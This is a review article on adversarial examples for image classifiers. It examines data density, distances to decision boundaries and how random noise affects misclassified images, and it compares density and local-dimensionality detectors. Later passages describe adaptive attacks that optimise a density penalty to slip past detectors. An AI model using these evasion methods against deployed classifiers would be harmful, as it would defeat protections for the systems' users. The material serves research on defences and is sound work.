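# Local data density around adversarial examples and how noise can restore correct classification

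## Classifiers, adversarial examples and three meanings of density

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier assigns it the wrong class. People often cannot see the change. The best-known cases are pictures. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions altered stop signs that computer-vision systems classified as speed limit signs.

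Much research on adversarial examples concerns how to make them, or how to train classifiers that resist them. Another line of work examines how near an adversarial example lies to its original image and to other images, which class the classifier gives to the points around it, and how random noise changes the class probabilities. If the misclassified image lies in a small region surrounded by the correct class, a little noise should move it back into that class, which could both reveal the attack and undo it. Some studies find that noise does restore the correct class. Others find that it almost never does, or that attacked images keep their wrong class under small noise more reliably than clean images keep their correct one. Comparing these findings requires knowing which attack made the images, how large the noise was, and which of several meanings of "density" each study uses.

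### From pixels to probabilities

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale each number to run from 0 to 1. Since image files store 256 levels of brightness, the smallest possible change is then 1/255. Each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so we can speak of the distance between two images and the region around an image.

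A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. The last hidden layer outputs another list of numbers, called the image's features and usually written φ(x) for an image x. The final layer has one list of weights per class. For each class, it multiplies each feature by the corresponding weight and adds up the products to get a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "deer" become probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit.

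The difference between two logits is the log-odds of one class against the other. In the example, the log-odds of cat against dog are 2, which makes cat e², or about 7.4, times as probable as dog. Several of the tests for adversarial examples use log-odds because probabilities barely change near 100%. With two classes, log-odds of 10 and of 20 both give a probability that rounds to 100%, but overturning the second prediction takes twice as large a change in the log-odds.

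A class's decision region is the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, where the two leading logits are equal and the log-odds between them are zero. For a classifier without hidden layers, the boundaries are flat and each region is a polyhedron (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015, *DeepFool*). The distance from a point to a flat boundary is the size of the log-odds divided by the rate at which they change along the steepest direction. An input that is classified with high confidence can therefore be close to a boundary. For example, log-odds of 10 that fall by 20 per unit of distance reach zero after half a unit. A deep network's boundaries can curve, in which case the formula is only approximate and only holds for points near the boundary.

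### Two ways of attacking an image

Given an original image x with true class y, an adversarial example is a valid image x + δ, where δ is a small perturbation, that the classifier assigns to a class other than y. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

Calling a perturbation "small" requires a measure of its size. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. These measures can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Turning one value of a CIFAR-10 image from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 by both measures. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.031 but an L2 distance of about 1.74. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating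 the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define both and add that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, works with a fixed budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out as a search for the highest loss among all images within a distance ε of the original. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is; a common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. The procedure runs as follows:

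1. Start at the original, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a change to the pixels raises the loss fastest.
3. Take a small step that way. Under an L-infinity budget the step moves every value up or down by the same amount α, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If the result lies outside the budget, project it back to the nearest allowed point.
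5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

The PGD loop can continue after the predicted class changes. If the loss keeps rising once the image has crossed the boundary, PGD keeps pushing the image deeper into the wrong region for as long as the budget allows.

A minimum-norm attack has no budget and searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, makes a linear approximation of the classifier near the current point, takes the shortest step to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats this until the class changes. The steps can converge to a point exactly on the classifier's boundary, so DeepFool lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

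The Carlini and Wagner attack uses a different method but can also produce images near the decision boundary. For a target class t, it minimises the squared L2 length of the perturbation plus a constant c times a penalty. The penalty is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, with a minimum of −κ. The attack searches for the smallest c with which it still succeeds. When κ is zero, the penalty stops falling once the target's logit equals the highest other logit, so the length term keeps the image at the boundary. When κ is 10, the penalty keeps falling until the target's logit is 10 above the next highest.

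An attack's name therefore does not fully determine where its images end up. A Carlini-Wagner attack with a large κ places them deep inside the wrong class's region. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, point out that an iterative gradient attack can stop at the first misclassification or keep perturbing the image after it. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, build a minimum-norm attack from PGD steps by shrinking the perturbation budget whenever the current image is adversarial and enlarging it whenever it is not.

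How far an adversarial example lies past the decision boundary affects how often noise restores the correct class. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the log-odds of the wrong class against the true class are −6 at the original image and rise by 12 per unit of L2 distance along the attack's path, so the boundary lies at a distance of 0.5. DeepFool stops at 0.51, where the log-odds are +0.12, while PGD with an L2 budget of 1 ends at +6. If random noise then shifts the log-odds with a standard deviation of 1, the DeepFool image returns to its true class in about 45% of noisy copies, and the PGD image in about one in a billion. This calculation assumes that noise raises the log-odds as often as it lowers them, which may not hold near an adversarial example.

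### How far random noise moves an image

Gaussian noise of size s adds an independent random number to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Uniform noise of size a draws each number from the interval between −a and a, with all values equally likely, so its standard deviation is a/√3, or about 0.58a. The noise in two experiments with "noise of 0.1" may therefore differ in strength by a factor of about 1.7 if one uses Gaussian noise and the other uniform noise.

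Noise that looks faint in each pixel moves an image a long distance in total. The squared L2 length of the noise is the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Each squared change averages s², so for D pixel values the sum averages D × s² and the length is close to s√D. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so √D is about 55.4 and Gaussian noise with s = 0.1 moves an image by about 5.5. For the Inception v3 network, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, √D is about 518.

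The length of the noise vector also hardly varies between draws. Its standard deviation is about s/√2, which is 0.07 in the CIFAR-10 case, against a mean of 5.5. Nearly all noisy copies therefore lie in a thin shell around the image, and finding out which classes lie closer in requires repeating the experiment with smaller noise. Although the copies are far from the image, they have moved very little in any direction chosen beforehand. Along the line from the adversarial example to its original, the typical shift is s, here 0.1, out of a total of 5.5.

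The same factor of √D relates L2 and L-infinity attack budgets, because a perturbation that changes no value by more than ε has an L2 length of at most ε√D. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) uses this relation to pair the two budgets.

### Three quantities that go by the name of density

Data density is the amount of natural data near a point. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) describes density as the closeness of samples within a bounded region, and uses "class density" when counting only the samples of one class. Nobody knows the true density of natural images, so researchers estimate it from examples. The kernel density estimate of Feinman and colleagues is the sum of exp(−d²/σ²) over all training images of the predicted class, where d is each image's distance from the input. They measure d between features rather than raw pixels because they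 expect the data to have a simpler shape in feature space. The bandwidth σ sets how far each example's influence reaches. The estimate spikes around single examples when σ is too small and blurs separate clusters together when it is too large.

The distance to the nearest known example is a different quantity because it depends on only one image. Roth and colleagues use a relative form, dividing the adversarial example's distance from its original by its distance from the nearest other image. Only an experimenter can compute this ratio, because a defender who receives a suspicious image does not have the original.

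The class share under noise is the fraction of many noisy copies of an input that the classifier assigns to a given class. Measuring it requires no data beyond the input. The result depends on the classifier and on the kind and size of the noise. It differs from the average class probability. If the classifier gives every copy 60% for dog and 40% for cat, the dog share is 100%, while the average dog probability is 60%.

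The three meanings of density give different results in a small two-dimensional example. There are 100 known examples each of cats, dogs and deer. One cat lies at (−0.2, 0) and the other 99 at (−5, 0). All the dogs lie at (1.5, 0) and all the deer at (0, 10). The classifier labels a point "cat" if its horizontal coordinate is below −0.1, "dog" if it is above 1, and "deer" if it is in between. An attacker moves the lone cat by 0.2 to (0, 0), which the classifier labels "deer".

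| Measured at (0, 0) | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest example | 0.2 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Kernel density, σ = 1 | 0.96 | 10.5 | almost 0 |
| Kernel density, σ = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.01 | almost 0 |
| Class share, Gaussian noise s = 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 84% |
| Class share, Gaussian noise s = 1 | 46% | 16% | 38% |

The example nearest to the input is a cat. With a bandwidth of σ = 1, the data density is highest for dogs. Under small noise, the classifier labels most of the surrounding points as deer, although there is no deer data nearby. The result depends as much on the settings as on which quantity is used. Halving the bandwidth makes the density highest for cats instead of dogs, and with ten times the noise, more points are classified as cat than as deer.

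Feinman and colleagues describe related cases for a two-class classifier, which show that an example's distance from the data does not determine its distance from the decision boundary. An adversarial example may lie far from all data of the class it is assigned, where a density estimate can detect it. It may lie close to that data but well away from the boundary, in a pocket of the wrong class, which they consider especially hard to detect. Or it may lie close to both the boundary and the data of both classes.

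"Dense" also has a mathematical meaning. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) suggests that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable and yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies near virtually every test image. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the analogy with a classifier that correctly separates positive from negative numbers except when the number is rational. Every number then has errors arbitrarily close to it, but a number drawn at random has zero probability of being one. Under noise, the class share of the errors would therefore be zero. "Dense" in this sense describes where the errors lie, not how much natural data is nearby.

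### Measuring a defence

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. A looser threshold raises both rates, so neither is very informative alone. Some papers report the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate. This area equals the probability that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, and guessing gives 50%. A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare attacks are. With a detection rate of 99%, a false positive rate of 1% and one attack per thousand inputs, about ten in eleven alarms are false.

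Detecting an adversarial example does not recover its true class. Methods that try to recover it need a further measure, corrected accuracy, the share of inputs assigned their true class after the method is applied. This measure needs separate figures for adversarial and clean inputs, because a method that corrects errors on adversarial inputs can also cause errors on clean ones.

All these numbers depend on the attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) explains that a weak attack may fail to find a perturbation that exists, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. This problem affects detectors and repair methods even more, because an attack aimed at the bare classifier isn't designed to get past them. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence in full and builds the perturbation to defeat it. Against a detector that flags inputs of low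 estimated density, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) first makes an ordinary adversarial example and then runs a second optimisation that also raises its density score. Against a defence that adds random noise, Roth and colleagues use an attack that averages the loss over 100 noisy copies at each PGD step, so that the perturbation works for typical noise as well as for the exact image.

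## How far adversarial examples lie from their originals and from other images

A small perturbation budget keeps an adversarial example close to its original. Roth and colleagues compared this distance with the spacing of images in CIFAR-10. They attacked test images with PGD and divided each adversarial example's L2 distance to its original by its L2 distance to the nearest other image in the training or test set. A ratio of 1 would mean that the nearest other image was as close as the original.

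The attack used L-infinity budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, the default, it succeeded on almost all images. The L2 version used these budgets multiplied by √3072, which gives 0.43, 0.87 and 1.74.

| PGD attack | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.021 ± 0.005 | 0.039 ± 0.010 | 0.075 ± 0.018 |
| L2 (budget × √3072) | 0.023 ± 0.006 | 0.043 ± 0.012 | 0.088 ± 0.019 |

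Even in the largest case, the nearest other image is about 11 times as far away as the original is. The L2 ratios are slightly higher because an L-infinity perturbation reaches the matching L2 length only if it changes all 3,072 values by the full budget.

The ratio roughly doubles whenever the attack budget doubles, because the budget largely determines the distance to the original and the dataset determines the distance to other images. The network only influences the direction of the perturbation. A random perturbation of length 1.74 would give about the same ratio as the L2 attack, usually without changing the predicted class. The table therefore shows the size of the attack budget relative to the distances between images, and contains almost no information about how the classifier labels the surrounding points.

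### The distance between classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L-infinity distance from each unmodified image to the nearest training image with a different label. It covered CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs in nine classes). The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset.

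| Dataset | Test image to training image | Training image to training image | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

A handful of SVHN and Restricted ImageNet images were set aside because they were very noisy or appeared twice with conflicting labels. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) found the same minimum distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes, 0.211765 (54/255), over the training and test sets together. Two images of different classes would therefore each have to move by at least 27/255 to meet, which is more than three times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

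These distances show less separation between classes than they seem to, because L-infinity distance counts only the largest difference among an image's 3,072 values. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement after giving the images random labels. The smallest distance between differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, but the average distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label fell only from 0.479 to 0.476. With ten random labels, an image's nearest neighbour has a different label nine times out of ten, so 0.476 is close to the average distance to the nearest image of any class. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, the nearest image of another class is therefore almost as close as the nearest image overall.

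The two studies use different norms, but their distances can be compared roughly. Dividing the L2 budgets of Roth and colleagues by their ratios puts the nearest other image at an L2 distance of about 19 or 20 at every budget, a typical difference of 0.36 per pixel value. In the data of Yang and colleagues, the nearest image by L-infinity distance differs by at most 0.48 in any value, on average. Its L2 distance is therefore at most 0.48 × √3072, or about 27, and the nearest image by L2 distance can be no further away.

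A distance of 20 is below this ceiling but suspiciously close to it, because the typical pixel difference between two photographs would have to be three quarters of the largest one. If the differences were spread evenly between −0.48 and 0.48, the distance would be about 15. PGD may not have used its full L2 budget, in which case the division overstates the distance. Or the network may have taken pixel values from −1 to 1 without the budget being rescaled to match, in which case the distance would be about 10 in the usual units. The ratio's order of magnitude doesn't depend on this, since dividing 8/255 by the average L-infinity distance of 0.479 gives 0.065, not far from the 0.075 and 0.088 in the table.

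### Why a nearby original does not make noise lead back to it

Roth and colleagues infer from their small ratios that noise should shift an adversarial example's features towards the original class rather than towards any other neighbouring class. Their test only partly supports this. As they added small to moderate noise, the true class's probability rose faster than that of the most probable other class, but it never became the highest.

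Gaussian noise with s = 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5. For an adversarial example, this movement is almost at right angles to the line to its original, so an example that started 1.74 away ends up √(1.74² + 5.5²), or about 5.8, away. The original is still much nearer than any other image, whether the others are at a distance of 10 or 20. If the nearest image determined the predicted class, the classifier would give almost every noisy copy the true class, and it would also have classified the adversarial example correctly before the noise was added.

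The results of Yang and colleagues show that the spacing of the data does little to determine how robust a network is. They proved that whenever the classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that no perturbation smaller than r can fool. This classifier picks the class whose full set of possible images lies nearest to the input. A network they trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way classified 93.81% of clean test images correctly, but 0% under attack with a budget of 0.031. They then trained the same architecture with a method designed for robustness and, as a proof of concept, gave it access to the test images. This network classified 99.99% of them correctly under attack, although the distances between the images were the same.

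*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes an explanation for how an image can be so close to a region of the wrong class when all the images of that class are far away. Natural images lie on or near a thin surface, the image manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. In this account, training first brings the decision boundary close to the surface, then bends it slightly into "dimples" so that it passes on the correct side of each training image. An attack moves an image off the surface at roughly a right angle, crossing the boundary after a small distance ε and continuing for about another ε. The image is then in a large region that the network assigns to the wrong class, although no natural images lie there. The nearest real image of that class is in a quite different direction, along the surface.

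The region of inputs that a network assigns to a class can also extend far from that class's data. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reversed the usual attack by changing images as much as possible while lowering the loss for the true class. With perturbations that left a photograph badly blurred, the Inception v3 network still assigned the original class in most cases. Other networks mostly did not, which suggests that these distant parts of a region are specific to each network. Being close to an image of a class is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an input to be assigned that class.

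### What a nearest-neighbour lookup would recover

A defender could classify inputs without the network by storing a large set of labelled images and giving each input the label of the nearest one. This undoes the attack if the set includes the original image. For example, an input within 8/255 of a CIFAR-10 image in L-infinity distance is at least 46/255 from every CIFAR-10 image of another class. But a defender who already has a labelled copy of the original doesn't need a classifier, and attackers can start from a new photograph that isn't in the set.

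If the original is not among the images searched, the result depends on how much closer the nearest image of the true class is to the original than the nearest image of any other class. Suppose these distances are d and d + δ. A perturbation shorter than δ/2 leaves the true-class neighbour at less than d + δ/2 and every image of another class at more than d + δ/2, so the lookup still gives the true class. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, prove this for L2 distance. Training images are their own nearest neighbours, so the lookup still gives their true class after any perturbation smaller than half the distance between the classes. The same guarantee holds for all test images only as the amount of training data approaches infinity.

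The argument also works for L-infinity distance, where a budget of 8/255 requires a margin of 16/255, or 0.063. Averages reported by Yang and colleagues suggest that few CIFAR-10 test images have that much margin. The nearest training image of another class is on average only about 0.004 further from a test image than the nearest training image of any class. Since this difference is never negative, fewer than about one test image in ten can have a margin of 0.063.

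That calculation concerns an attacker who targets the lookup. An attack on the network moves the image in a direction chosen to fool the network, which often leaves the nearest neighbour unchanged. The lookup then returns the label it would have given the original, whether right or wrong. In 135 two-class problems drawn from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Hagai and Weiss found that the lookup had higher average accuracy under attack than TRADES, a method that trains a network on attacked images. However, separating two classes is much easier than choosing among ten, and the nearly equal distances in CIFAR-10 make pixel distance a poor guide to class there.

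*Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (2019) describes a defence that searches about 50 billion web images for the input's nearest neighbours and classifies those instead of the input. A database this large is more likely to contain a close match, even if it lacks the original image. The search relies on features from a neural network, and features from earlier layers withstood attacks better. The tests covered only attackers with partial or no knowledge of the system, so they don't show how well it would resist an adaptive attack.

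### Distance to the decision boundary

Whether noise changes the predicted class depends on where the decision boundaries are. Roth and colleagues credit *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) with a finding similar to their distance ratios, but that study measured distances to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues started at clean inputs and moved in a straight line until the prediction changed, in three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random input that the model assigned to another class. On MNIST and on a set of Android apps, the boundary was nearest in the adversarial direction and furthest in the random one. For one MNIST network, the average L2 distance in the adversarial direction was 1.64. The attack used perturbations of length 5, about three times the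 average distance needed to change the prediction.

On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues measured where the line from an original image to its PGD adversarial example crosses the decision boundary, the point where the logits of the true class and the wrong class are equal. On average, the crossing was 43% of the way from the original.

Roth and colleagues also used DeepFool to estimate the distance from each point on the line to the nearest decision boundary, with a binary search to locate the boundary precisely. The average L2 distance was 0.27 for the originals and 0.37 for the adversarial examples. Since the adversarial examples were somewhat further from a boundary, they conclude that closeness to the boundary cannot be what makes such examples detectable.

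The two measurements may involve different boundaries. The crossing point is on the boundary between the true class and the wrong class, in the direction of the attack, whereas DeepFool searches for the nearest boundary with any class in any direction. With a perturbation of up to 1.74, the crossing can be as much as 0.75 from the original, more than twice the DeepFool distance of 0.27, so PGD evidently does not take the shortest route out of the original region. From the adversarial example, the shortest route out of the wrong region may lead to a third class instead of the true one.

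Taken alone, these distances suggest that noise should change the classification of natural images more often than that of adversarial ones. If the nearest boundary were flat and no other boundary mattered, Gaussian noise with s = 0.1 would push about one in 290 noisy copies across it from a distance of 0.27, but only about one in 9,000 from a distance of 0.37. Real boundaries can curve, and an image may have many of them at similar distances, so a single average distance is not enough to predict how often noise will change the classification.

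### Why some adversarial examples lie at the boundary

Cao and Gong's key observation in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (2017) is that adversarial examples are close to the classification boundary. Their evidence is a set of Carlini-Wagner examples made from an MNIST image of a zero, one for each of the nine wrong digits. They drew 10,000 random points from a small cube around each example, and the network correctly labelled most of the points as zeros. They set the attack's confidence parameter, κ, to zero, which keeps its examples at the boundary. For the gradient-sign attacks, they likewise searched for the smallest budget that succeeded. Their observation holds for such attacks, but not for PGD with a fixed budget.

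*Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) compares several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step that changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount. OptMargin, the paper's own variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack, must also fool the network on 19 slightly shifted copies of the image. The paper reports the typical change per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255, and multiplying by √3072/255 converts this to L2 distance.

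| Attack | Typical change per value (of 255) | L2 distance from original |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.824 | 0.18 |
| OptMargin | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 40 | 2.86 | 0.62 |
| Fast gradient sign, 8/255 | 8.00 | 1.74 |

A minimum-norm attack stops at the decision boundary, so the length of its perturbation is an estimate of the original's distance from that boundary. The 0.18 here is of the same order as the 0.27 that Roth and colleagues found for natural images on a different network. An L2 budget of 1.74 is more than six times either distance, so PGD can continue well past the boundary into the wrong class's region.

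Distance depends on the attacker's aim as well as the budget. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) reports that attack images lay very close to the decision boundary when the attacker ignored random noise, and farther from it when the attacker optimised them to survive Gaussian noise.

On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues also moved outwards from each image in 1,000 random orthogonal directions and recorded the distance at which the predicted class changed. Carlini-Wagner examples with κ = 0 were very close to the original class's region in most directions. OptMargin and fast-gradient examples were further from the boundary, but random noise still changed their class more easily than that of natural images.

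Roth and colleagues found adversarial examples further from the boundary (0.37) than natural images (0.27), which can be consistent with the results for random directions. The attacks and networks differ, and so does the quantity measured. DeepFool looks for the shortest way out of a region, while random directions sample the ways out that noise is likely to take. According to *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the boundary around a natural image is close in a few directions and further away in most. A natural image can therefore have a boundary only 0.27 away and still keep its class under much larger random noise. An adversarial example whose nearest boundary is 0.37 away can be less stable if moderately close boundaries lie in many more directions.

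## Detecting adversarial examples by estimating data density

A network can assign a class to large regions that contain no natural images of that class. If adversarial images fall in such regions, a defender could detect them by checking how much known data of the predicted class lies near an input. Feinman and colleagues support this low-density hypothesis by reasoning that moving an image along the surface on which natural images lie can change what it shows. Since an adversarial perturbation leaves the true class unchanged, they infer that it must push the image off that surface.

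The inference has exceptions, since a picture of a seven can also be changed along the surface and remain a seven. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) searched only among images that a generative model trained on MNIST could produce, and still found adversarial examples. The perturbations were on average about one and a half times as large as those of an unrestricted attack.

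In pixel space, the evidence for the hypothesis depends on the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* confirms that attacked MNIST digits differ measurably from natural ones. It attributes the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in natural digits and slightly positive after an attack. The same analysis found no difference on CIFAR-10. A general statistical test for whether two sets of images come from the same distribution also failed to distinguish 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images from natural ones.

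### Kernel density of the predicted class

For an input x whose predicted class has n training images x₁, …, xₙ, the kernel density score is

K(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

with the last-layer features φ and the bandwidth σ as before. The detector flags inputs with low scores.

In a made-up example, a network has a single feature, the bandwidth is 1, and four training images of dogs have feature values 2, 2, 2.5 and 2.5. A new photograph of a dog with the value 2.25 is 0.25 away from each of them and scores 0.94. An attacked picture of a cat, which the network also labels "dog", has the value 0.5. It is 1.5 away from two of the dogs and 2 away from the others, so it scores 0.06.

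Feinman and colleagues tracked the density score during an attack on a few MNIST digits. They used the basic iterative method, which, like PGD, repeats small gradient-sign steps. The image's estimated density under the original class fell while its density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step at which the prediction changed. An attacked image therefore moves toward the wrong class's data, and the detector works only if the image stops before reaching it.

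For images that come too close, they added a second score based on dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's hidden units. They ran each input through the network 50 times with different units switched off and measured how much the outputs varied. A logistic regression combined the two scores.

The tests covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The clean inputs included copies with random noise as large as the attack's changes, so a detector could not succeed just by detecting that an image had changed. Across all attacks, the combined detector reached an area under the curve of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN.

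Density and dropout uncertainty gave different results on an attack that ran for a fixed number of steps, taking images well past the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, 98.8% of the attacked images had a lower density than their originals, but only 4% had a higher dropout uncertainty. The network's predictions were more stable for these images, deep inside the wrong class's region, than for the clean ones. A detector that treats unstable predictions as a sign of attack would therefore rate these attacked images as less suspicious than their originals, while density could still be used to detect them.

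### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two points can have equally dense surroundings but differently arranged neighbours. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a normal and an adversarial point in two dimensions. Both have 50 neighbours at the same average distance and a kernel density of 0.92, but the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is about 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

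This quantity describes how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If data points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours. In a plane it multiplies them by four, and in a three-dimensional volume by eight. Given the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ rₖ from x to its k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹.

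The estimate is high when the nearest neighbours are almost as far away as the kth. It uses only ratios of distances, so moving all the neighbours ten times further away would greatly reduce the density but leave the estimate unchanged.

Ma and colleagues expect high values for adversarial examples because natural images lie near low-dimensional surfaces, while an attack can use every dimension of the pixel space. They also expect an attacked image's neighbours to come from the surfaces of several classes, which together span more dimensions than any single surface.

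The detector bases its estimate on an input's nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean images, using 20 neighbours on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 on SVHN. It repeats the estimate at every layer of the network, and a logistic regression trained on clean, noisy and attacked images combines the results. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images became distinguishable only in the last, fully connected layers, and most clearly in the final softmax output.

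The batch size affects what the estimate measures. A batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about ten from each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours of even an ordinary dog image must include other classes. If ten dogs lie at a distance of 1 and ten other images at a distance of 10, the formula gives 0.87. For an attacked image between two classes, with ten neighbours at a distance of 5 and ten at 10, it gives 2.9. A high value can therefore mean only that the input is outside every class's cluster. If an attack pushed the image further, into the cluster of the wrong class, the estimate would return to 0.87.

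The table gives the area under the curve on CIFAR-10 as a percentage. The saliency-map attack changes a small number of pixels by a large amount.

| Attack | Density and dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | Density alone (Ma and colleagues) | Local dimensionality (Ma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 72.2 | 64.9 | 82.4 |
| Iterative, stops when the class changes | 81.1 | 68.4 | 82.5 |
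| Iterative, fixed number of steps | 95.4 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Saliency map | 91.5 | 85.8 | 95.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 92.2 | 91.4 | 98.9 |

The last row compares different versions of the attack. Feinman and colleagues used the version that limits the number of changed pixels, while Ma and colleagues used the one that minimises L2 distance. Local dimensionality also did better than density for every attack on MNIST and SVHN.

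A detector trained on one attack might fail on others. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues trained theirs only on fast-gradient images, and it still scored between 82% and 93% on the other four attacks. A detector trained the same way using the dropout score got 2.7% on the attack with a fixed number of steps, which means it ranked nearly all the attacked images as less suspicious than the clean ones.

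### How an attacker optimises the density score

The attacks in the table targeted only the classifier. An adaptive attack can also raise the density score, because the score is a smooth function of the features, and the features are a differentiable function of the pixels. The attacker can therefore use gradients to raise the density as well as the logit of the wrong class. The detector adds only one constraint, and the attacker has thousands of pixel values to adjust.

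*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* does this by adding a penalty to the Carlini-Wagner attack:

max(−log K(x′) − ε, 0),

where x′ is the attacked image and ε is the median of −log K over the training set. The penalty disappears once the attacked image scores at least as high as half of the training images. In the one-feature example, the median training score is 0.89. The attacked cat has a penalty of 2.67 at its starting value of 0.5. This falls to 1.32 at a feature value of 1, to 0.44 at 1.5 and to zero at 2, where the cat has reached the first two dogs.

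On MNIST, the attack produced images that the detector did not flag, but the average L2 length of the perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice the changes. The attack also succeeded without the defender's data. When the defender used 95% of the training images and the attacker estimated the density from the other 5%, the perturbations were the same length.

The paper did not run this attack on CIFAR-10 because the detector already failed there against the ordinary attack. In 80% of cases, the attacked image had a higher density score than its original. This contradicts the other studies, in which Feinman and colleagues found lower density in 92% of their Carlini-Wagner images and Ma and colleagues obtained an area under the curve of 91% with the same L2 attack. The printed formula for the score lacks its minus sign, which would reverse the ranking, but the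 detector's success on MNIST suggests that this is a misprint. None of the studies isolates the cause of the disagreement, but the networks differed, and Ma and colleagues found that the density detector is sensitive to its bandwidth, which they had chosen to give the best average detection of these attacks.

The disagreement over whether ordinary attacks land in sparse regions matters less because an attacker can avoid those regions with small perturbations, as Pang, Du and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*. On their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the density detector reached an area under the curve of 95.3% against the plain Carlini-Wagner attack. When they added the density penalty to the attack, practically every attacked image scored above the training median. The perturbations had an average L2 length of about 0.27, less than a sixth of the 1.74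 allowed for PGD in many experiments.

### Confident attacks on the dimensionality detector

Detection based on local dimensionality at first seemed to withstand an adaptive attack. Ma and colleagues added their score to the Carlini-Wagner objective in the same way, and the attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images.

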